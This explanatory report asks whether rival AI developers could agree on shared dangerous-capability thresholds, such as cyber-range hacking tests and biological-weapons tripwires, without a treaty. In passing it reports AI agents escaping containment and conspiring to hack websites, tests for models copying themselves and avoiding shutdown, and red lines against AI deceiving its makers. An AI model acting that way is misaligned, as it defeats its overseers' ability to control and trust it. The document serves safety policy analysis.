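# Could rival AI companies and commentators agree on observable safety thresholds without a treaty?

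## What a safety threshold is, and what agreeing on one without a treaty means

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the company developing a model must add protections, slow down or stop. Since 2023 several leading companies have written thresholds into their own policies, each with its own wording and tests. Rival companies might instead agree on shared thresholds, so that every company would have to act on the same test result. It is less clear whether they could do so without a treaty between governments.

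Suppose two rival companies agree that passing a certain test signals danger in a model. A year later both finish new models, and one of them passes. The company that made it must protect it or hold it back while its competitor keeps selling, and it will want to know whether the competitor would have done the same.

In April 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI both completed a hacking test that no earlier model had, but only OpenAI's policy set a threshold for hacking ability. The test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which evaluators measure how well a model can hack. This one imitated a corporate network and took 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, succeeded in two of ten. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues,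 2026) compares how the two companies responded. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached its threshold and released the model with extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic had earlier listed hacking in its policy as a possible danger whose threshold it could not yet define, but it removed the category in February without defining one. Mythos Preview's stronger result therefore did not require any action under Anthropic's policy, and any care the company took with the model was voluntary. If both companies had accepted a common floor, a minimum that every developer shares and any developer may make stricter for itself, both would have had to add safeguards that month.

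### Tests, thresholds and promises

The relevant companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As that level rises, companies can join the group or fall out of it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an ideal test for advice on chemical or biological weapons. Experimenters would give two groups of people with no relevant training the same basic equipment, give only one group the model, and see which group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can approximate it by having volunteers attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. This is slow and expensive, and most evaluators have instead asked the model questions about chemistry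 and biology. Poor prompting can make a model look less capable than it is, and having the answers in its training data can make it look more capable.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, stated in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards, slow down or stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls it a tripwire and offers criteria for choosing one. The ability must have a plausible route to very large harm. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. The protections must also be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones at once without a threshold. The wording should let a tester work out the hardest relevant test, and the ability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky lists six candidates: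 advising a nonexpert on chemical or biological weapons, strengthening a state's chemical or biological weapons programme, strengthening a state's hacking programme, greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws, making mass persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research itself.

A safeguard is any measure that makes an ability less dangerous once a model has it. Some safeguards restrict users' access to the ability, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations or vetting customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and undo its training to refuse, so that training provides very little protection if the weights are poorly secured.

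An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows a given ability (the threshold), a given measure (the safeguard) will be in place. In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, the ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises to offer such a model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user seeking that advice, and to store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. Until it can do this, the developer should not deploy the model or even keep it. This last requirement is demanding because it can mean pausing development. A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published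 or updated one in 2025.

By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the dangerous model already exists. Developers therefore also use precursor tests, which they expect a model to pass before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky would design these by working backwards from a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A good precursor test is one that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. A model that fails it is very probably not dangerous in that respect, provided that the testers drew out the best it could do. Passing leaves open whether the model is dangerous, so developers leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, strengthening safeguards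 on new models because the models had triggered an early-warning test or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

### What a threshold can measure

The cyber-range result is a capability threshold, meaning one based on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues propose that safeguards be required once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The threshold has to specify a budget because models did up to 59 per cent better on this range when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

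The number of attempts also affects whether a model crosses a threshold. Anterola and colleagues would act only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But they chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end rises above zero after a single success, so their rule amounts to checking whether the model ever succeeds. A model that succeeds in one run out of twenty on average has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Two companies that signed the same text but ran different numbers of trials would therefore be applying different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues do want evaluators to fix the number of trials beforehand.

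A threshold on expected harm states directly how much harm is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a risk threshold and point to industries that rely on them. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For the misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as

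N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P the probability that an attack succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The model's contribution is the difference between this product with AI and without it. To take invented figures, 1,000 attacks a year with a 2 per cent success rate and $5 million of damage each make $100 million. If a model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $150 million, and $50 million of that is due to the model.

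Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 if only vetted customers have access, and possibly more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights. The same model can therefore fall below a harm threshold while it stays inside the company and exceed it once released to the public. The method's weakness is its inputs. They start from an estimate that cybercrime already causes about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they set the release factors by their own judgement.

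Computing power is far easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models as posing systemic risk when their training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it gives their developers extra duties of testing, security and incident reporting. But computing power predicts capability only loosely, and capability is an imperfect guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would first use computing power to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They would have companies use estimates of harm to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability results until estimates of harm become more reliable.

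Thresholds on the speed of AI progress address a risk that isn't tied to one kind of attack. If AI systems take over AI research, every other danger may arrive before defenders can prepare for it. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. To apply it, evaluators would have to choose a measure of progress, which in this proposal is benchmark scores, establish the earlier trend, and decide whether a given model has pushed progress that far above it. Unlike a test on a cyber range, this measures progress across the whole field, and some of the acceleration will have happened before anyone can confirm it.

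### Four forms of agreement short of a treaty

In the loosest form of agreement, companies separately adopt similar policies, as they largely have already. Bengio and colleagues find that most safety frameworks cover the same dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous behaviour, but differ in how they define the thresholds, how often they require tests and how large a safety margin they leave. Companies have no obligations to one another under this arrangement, and each can change its policy alone.

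In a joint public pledge, several companies agree to the same text. Sixteen companies did this in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), or the Seoul commitments for short. Among other things, they promised to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each signatory still chooses its own thresholds. A company that breaks such a pledge may lose customers, staff or political goodwill, but a pledge by itself gives nobody a legal remedy.

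Without a treaty, rival developers could each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, which would run the same tests on every model and report the results under the same rules. The rivals would not need contracts with one another or access to one another's models. Anterola and colleagues have worked out part of what the auditor would need. The cyber-range test is easier because outsiders can run it. To judge whether a developer's safeguards really limit access, the auditor would also need inside information about how often false identities get past customer checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the company guards its model weights. They describe their common floor as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable" because no existing body can compel such audits across companies and impose consequences.

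Finally, a single government can convene an accord among companies. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories are to meet regularly to settle safety standards (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A government can go further and write thresholds into its own law. This is still not a treaty, because the state binds companies within its jurisdiction but takes on no obligations to other states.

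### What a treaty adds, and what it costs

Under a treaty, states have obligations to one another. If one government lets its companies ignore a threshold, the others have formal grounds to complain and perhaps to impose sanctions. States can also agree to admit inspectors to sites on their territory, even if the sites' owners object. Each member state must apply the terms to every developer under its jurisdiction, so a company cannot avoid the terms by declining to sign. A treaty does not bind countries that don't join, though its members can put those countries at a disadvantage.

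A treaty with inspections can take many years to negotiate and bring into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspection system of this kind, opened for signature in January 1993 after more than a decade of talks and took effect in April 1997. By comparison, the leading models on the cyber range went from completing no full attacks in February 2026 to completing six in ten that April. A voluntary agreement does not rule out a treaty, and the Carnegie Endowment presents voluntary commitments partly as a way to try out rules that regulators could later adopt.

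### The argument in six premises

The argument for agreeing without a treaty is that frontier developers could bind themselves to shared thresholds soon enough to matter, without waiting for states to reach a binding agreement. This argument has six premises.

1. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on what to measure. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for decades may accept the same if-then commitment, because the second person expects it to cost little beyond the testing.
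2. Frontier developers can agree on where the lines lie, at least to the extent of a common floor.
3. Rivals can trust and check the results, including results on models that a competitor has not released.
4. Promises survive competition, so that a developer whose model crosses the line acts as it said it would, even when acting means losing ground.
5. The agreement is lawful, although competition law limits what rivals may settle among themselves, and somebody can enforce it.
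6. It covers enough developers that those outside cannot undo its effect by building and releasing the same capabilities without the safeguards.

All six have to hold for the same threshold. If rivals can check one another's hacking tests but not their biological ones, they have a basis for an agreement only about hacking.

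## Whether people who disagree about AI risk could agree on what to measure

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote both the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments and the tripwire proposal, argues that people who disagree about AI risk could agree on what to measure. He has a stake in if-then commitments. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea. He now works at Anthropic on the design of its safety framework, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*.

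### Agreeing on a conditional

Karnofsky sets aside the question of whether dangerous AI is near. People who disagree about that can still answer another question: if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, should its developer have to make sure that users can't get that help? Someone can say yes while doubting that such a model will ever exist.

Both sides then need a test for whether the condition holds. People worried about AI risk want a test that catches dangerous models, and sceptics want one that doesn't flag harmless models, so both have reason to want an accurate test. Each side also expects to be satisfied with the agreement, because it expects the results to confirm its own forecast. Meanwhile, evaluators know what to design tests for, and developers know which protections to start building.

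A shared threshold works only if both sides would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky therefore specifies how capable a model would have to be to set off each of his six tripwires.

| Area | Ability that would call for safeguards |
|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advises a person with a college education, but no expertise, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
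| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Brings several middling state programmes up to the standard of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023 |
| State hacking | Brings a middling state's remote hacking up to the standard of the best intelligence services |
| Software flaws | Dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new flaws or ways to exploit them |
| Persuasion | Dramatically increases the number of people persuaded per dollar |
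| AI research | Does all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024 |

Two people could agree to every row and still disagree about what counts as "dramatically" or "substantial". Karnofsky gives some figures, such as a better than 10 per cent chance of success for a novice with about $50,000 and six months, but only as examples that each party could adjust. He also thinks the case for the hacking tripwires is weaker than the case for some of the others. An engineered pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, whereas the 2017 NotPetya malware attack cost about $10 billion.

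He also doesn't expect everyone to accept the bargain. Testers will probably never be able to completely rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so people who think the danger is huge and imminent may find no version of the bargain cautious enough. At the other end, some people doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's drawbacks and benefits in advance.

### What a test result would change

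In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for results that would matter to both sides. In April and May 2023 their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded, funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with the other side, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

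The sceptics and the concerned participants barely changed their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse without recovery) rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and several of those who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' new attention to AI. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

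Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But their median estimates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. An if-then commitment suits this kind of disagreement.

The participants also forecast the answers to shorter-term questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. They disagreed most about whether the government would require developers to test models before release. The median concerned participant thought this 80 per cent likely and the median sceptic 10 per cent, but learning the answer would not have changed either one's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

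The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent.

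Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't give more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* adds that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

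The forecasts that assume a positive result are a bigger problem for Karnofsky's argument. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, ten times the earlier estimate, and the median concerned participant would put it at 25 per cent. Both would accept the same test result, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of 25. Karnofsky's compromise deals with disagreement about whether an ability will arrive, but these forecasters also disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

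### Texts that opponents have signed

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* described AI transforming the world within a few years as AI systems took over AI research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but gradual. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, listed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses that it rejected in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that society shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground was hard to find.

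In November 2025 the two camps nevertheless published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* camp conceded that AI might go on failing at routine tasks until at least 2029, and that its spread through the economy is broadly good. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that governments should guard against AI systems improving themselves without outside monitoring, the kind of danger the other camp had accused them of neglecting. Both camps wanted developers to be more open, independent auditors to check them, and governments to become better at tracking AI. They also agreed that AI shouldn't run critical systems on its own. Most of these points concern who should be able to look inside the companies, and they leave open what finding would oblige a developer to stop.

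Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where they tried to say what AI must never do. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among others, sets five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about whether it would cross one of the other lines.

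Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement". But the signatories already believed before the meeting that AI could threaten humanity's survival within their lifetimes. They bridged a political divide, but neither side had to give up a belief about the danger. The lines also lack tests, so a company whose researchers sign off on experiments that an AI system designs and runs could say that it has given human approval.

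Later work by overlapping groups adds some of the missing detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose minimum safeguards for the line on self-improvement. The group includes researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China and from Redwood Research, an American safety organisation.

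### The same evidence in November 2026

By late 2026 the argument had largely turned to whether AI can do AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but hold that its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organisations change. They still take the prospect of self-improving AI seriously and want early warning of it. They object that most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, while AI does much worse on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. They plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models.

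Three days after that essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the opposite lesson from AI's success on checkable tasks in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had also argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn made them less useful at work, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

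Patel and the three researchers are watching for the same thing but disagree about which tasks would reveal it. A shared test could include both kinds of task. It could also use the second half of Karnofsky's AI-research tripwire, which is a dramatic acceleration of progress by any mechanism. That wouldn't require anyone to decide which tasks matter.

### Moving the line after a model crosses it

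People may agree on a threshold and then reinterpret it once a model reaches it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have seen grounds for panic in AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, and in AI solving major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people who had denied that AI could do these things now say nobody ever doubted it, and name some new feat as the real warning.

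Some people have honest reasons to stay unworried when AI reaches a milestone. In the forecasting study, the median sceptic gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the median concerned participant's estimate, but expected such a success to raise the risk of catastrophe only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. A person who recorded that view in 2023 and is still unworried has been consistent. Without the record, nobody can tell this person from one who changed their threshold after AI met it.

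Vague wording causes misunderstandings even when everyone is sincere. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when forecasters are asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried one may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. He deserves credit for naming a sign and a date, but people could argue for years about whether a given product qualifies.

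*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as though they had made if-then commitments years ago. It argues that if they had promised in 2020 to pause when AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour, they would have to pause now. But anyone writing the 2020 promise today knows which lines models have already crossed, so they can choose one that requires a pause or one that doesn't.

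The better remedy is to put the test, the number of attempts and the name of the judge in writing before anyone has seen the model. Even then, a company can edit its own document. Anthropic removed hacking from its policy two months before its model completed the cyber range. In a shared text, the parties could require one another's consent to any change and exempt models already in testing from changes.

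### Agreeing on the result but not the response

People who agree that a model is dangerous may still want to do different things about it. Karnofsky wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying AI's benefits. By that standard, the forecasters' 25-fold disagreement matters a great deal. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a safeguard would halve its probability. Someone who puts the probability at 1 per cent should be willing to pay up to $50 billion for it, and someone who puts the probability at 25 per cent should be willing to pay up to $1.25 trillion. Both would accept tighter security at a cost of $20 billion, but only the second would accept a pause that cost $500 billion.

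The difference shrinks as the stakes grow, because even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies a large expense. One sceptic in the forecasting study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying. Another wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports similar agreement between Daniel Kokotajlo, an *AI 2027* author, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, but both thought a serious plan was needed either way.

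People also disagree about which responses work, however high they think the risk is. Karnofsky could imagine responding to an extremely persuasive model by locking it down, or by letting everyone use it so that people who ignore the rules gain no advantage. If a model were good at hacking, he would first want to know whether it helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens, so they put more weight on making society resilient than on slowing development. They would treat a test that found a dangerous capability as a reason to strengthen society's defences, and only as a weak reason to stop a company.

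An agreement that both camps could sign would therefore have to specify a response to each test and make it proportionate to what the test shows. Early-warning tests could trigger measures that are justified at either estimate of the risk, such as better protection of model weights and outside audits. A halt would need stronger evidence. Karnofsky's limit evals come closest to supplying it, because once a model passes one, testers have no harder practical test that could show it to be safe. A pass would also be the kind of evidence most likely to persuade the sceptics in the forecasting study, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

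## How far the companies' own thresholds already match

An agreement on tests and responses could build on thresholds that companies have already published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies' safety frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks include all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon and xAI set capability thresholds and give conditions for halting deployment, but not for halting development. Nvidia gives conditions for halting development but sets no capability thresholds.

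Counts like these make the policies look more alike than they are. METR listed hacking among the dangers that Anthropic's policy covered, although Anthropic had put off setting a threshold for it. The counts also go out of date. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and now commits to delaying development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

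### The wording side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies on biological weapons and automated AI research, and two of them have thresholds for hacking. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025.

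| Area | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
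| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | *High:* meaningfully helps novices | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Lets a well-resourced team do without scarce, world-leading experts | *Critical:* lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the technical work without people | No separate threshold |
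| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation | AI progress runs about five times faster than trend for several months | Substantially accelerates AI progress |

OpenAI defines its hacking threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. A model that can automate attacks on well-defended networks would reach OpenAI's High level, but it would add little harm by Google DeepMind's measure if attackers could already do the same damage without generative AI.

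The companies also use different baselines for biological weapons. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind again measures it against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. Evaluators could therefore agree on how much a model helped but disagree about how much it added beyond the baseline.

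### A common floor for hacking

Anterola and colleagues want to replace this mixture of wording with one standard, made up of a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it, so that outsiders can compare and audit the companies. They consider hacking the most promising case because OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies, and Anterola and colleagues consider a shared threshold at that level unachievable for now.

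They propose several floors, set at increasing levels of capability. The lowest would require safeguards as soon as a model completes the 32-step cyber range a single time. They preferred "any completion" to a success rate such as 5 per cent because a company could dispute any particular percentage. No model released before 2026 had completed the range. Higher floors would apply to models that find software flaws by themselves and to models that break into well-defended networks from start to finish.

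| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2024 | 1.7, with a tenth of the token budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
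| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's policy worked as an if-then commitment should, and the company published the test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a stronger record than GPT-5.5 on the cyber range and in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview could solve 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. The model also produced five novel exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. If the two companies had swapped policies that month, Anthropic would have had to add safeguards and OpenAI would not.

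The difference between the two models is less certain than the difference between the policies. Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent, and six in ten are compatible with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in six. The models also completed the same number of steps on average.

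An earlier report from the institute recorded three completions in ten attempts for Mythos Preview. With an agreed threshold of 50 per cent, the model would have been below the threshold on the earlier figure and above it on the later one. It would have met a threshold of at least one completion on both figures, which is a good reason to prefer that simpler rule.

### Putting a price on the danger

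Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much damage a model as capable as Mythos Preview would do if its developer offered it to the public. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and apply their expected-harm formula to each. They assume that AI increases the number of attacks and makes some kinds more likely to succeed, but doesn't change the harm from each successful attack. They estimate that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, about 14 per cent of the $500 billion they assume the world already loses to cybercrime each year.

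They compare this estimate with the $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than that amount of damage, or to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To bring the estimate down to $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce the model's effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

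Because of the wide range around the $500 billion alone, the extra harm could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The finding that public access exceeds $1 billion still holds. About 73 per cent of the estimated harm comes from mass-market crime such as phishing and ordinary malware, where AI may help defenders as much as attackers. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that and existing losses were at the bottom of the range, about $3.7 billion would remain. The finding on access limited to vetted customers is much less secure because it depends on the authors' guesses about how well customer checks and monitoring work.

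The comparison itself is a bigger weakness, because the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A model could add tens of billions of dollars of fraud without causing a catastrophe under the law. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that their lowest floor would stand without the dollar figures. Rival companies would find it easier to agree on the cyber-range result alone, because they could repeat that test but would have to argue over almost every input to the estimate.

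### Whether the floor still separates models

In April 2026, "any completion" separated two new models from all earlier ones, but it's unlikely to separate the leading models from one another now. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, the company's next model, was the first to meet its Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It should therefore have little trouble with the April range, and evaluators have since moved on to harder ones.

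The floor would still apply to developers that reach this level later, including any that publish their model weights. It would require the leading companies to keep their safeguards in place, which is useful, particularly while Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. But it wouldn't specify when anyone should add stronger safeguards or stop.

The companies' policies match least on that question. OpenAI requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. In August it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it slowed work on the model, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). Anthropic's policy would not have required anything specific for the hacking ability of an equally capable model. Google DeepMind has only one level for hacking, so its policy does not distinguish a model like GPT-5.5 from one like Astra.

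The higher floors that Anterola and colleagues propose are less developed. They suggest measuring how well models exploit software flaws with 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, but they don't set a pass mark. The best models succeeded on about 20 per cent of attempts. They think AI has already passed this floor for open-source software, where one system found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. METR quotes a rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires companies that sign the code to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. The same rule would help to keep a shared agreement from falling behind as models improve.

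### Biological weapons: similar words and no number

The companies' wording is closest on known biological and chemical weapons. All three would act if a model substantially helped people with limited expertise or resources. Anthropic has treated its leading models as crossing this threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year. Both called this a precaution because neither could establish that its model had the ability. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. All three judgements may be right because the models differ, but the companies have no common test that could confirm this.

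Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. The upper threshold, for novel weapons, then covered models that could "significantly help" teams backed by experts. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this description if it was read literally, but thought a literal reading missed the danger it had in mind.

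Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold in May. To meet it, a model must now be able to stand in for scarce experts, which is a higher bar than helping them. But the weapons in question now need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the old text required harm far beyond that. The new threshold may well be better, but in a shared agreement Anthropic's rivals would want a say in a change like this.

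Anterola and colleagues had hoped to calculate a floor for biological weapons, as they had for hacking, but concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. Criminals attack computer systems constantly, so analysts can check estimates against complaints and breach reports. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has useful data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate all three but have no record of events to check their estimates against.

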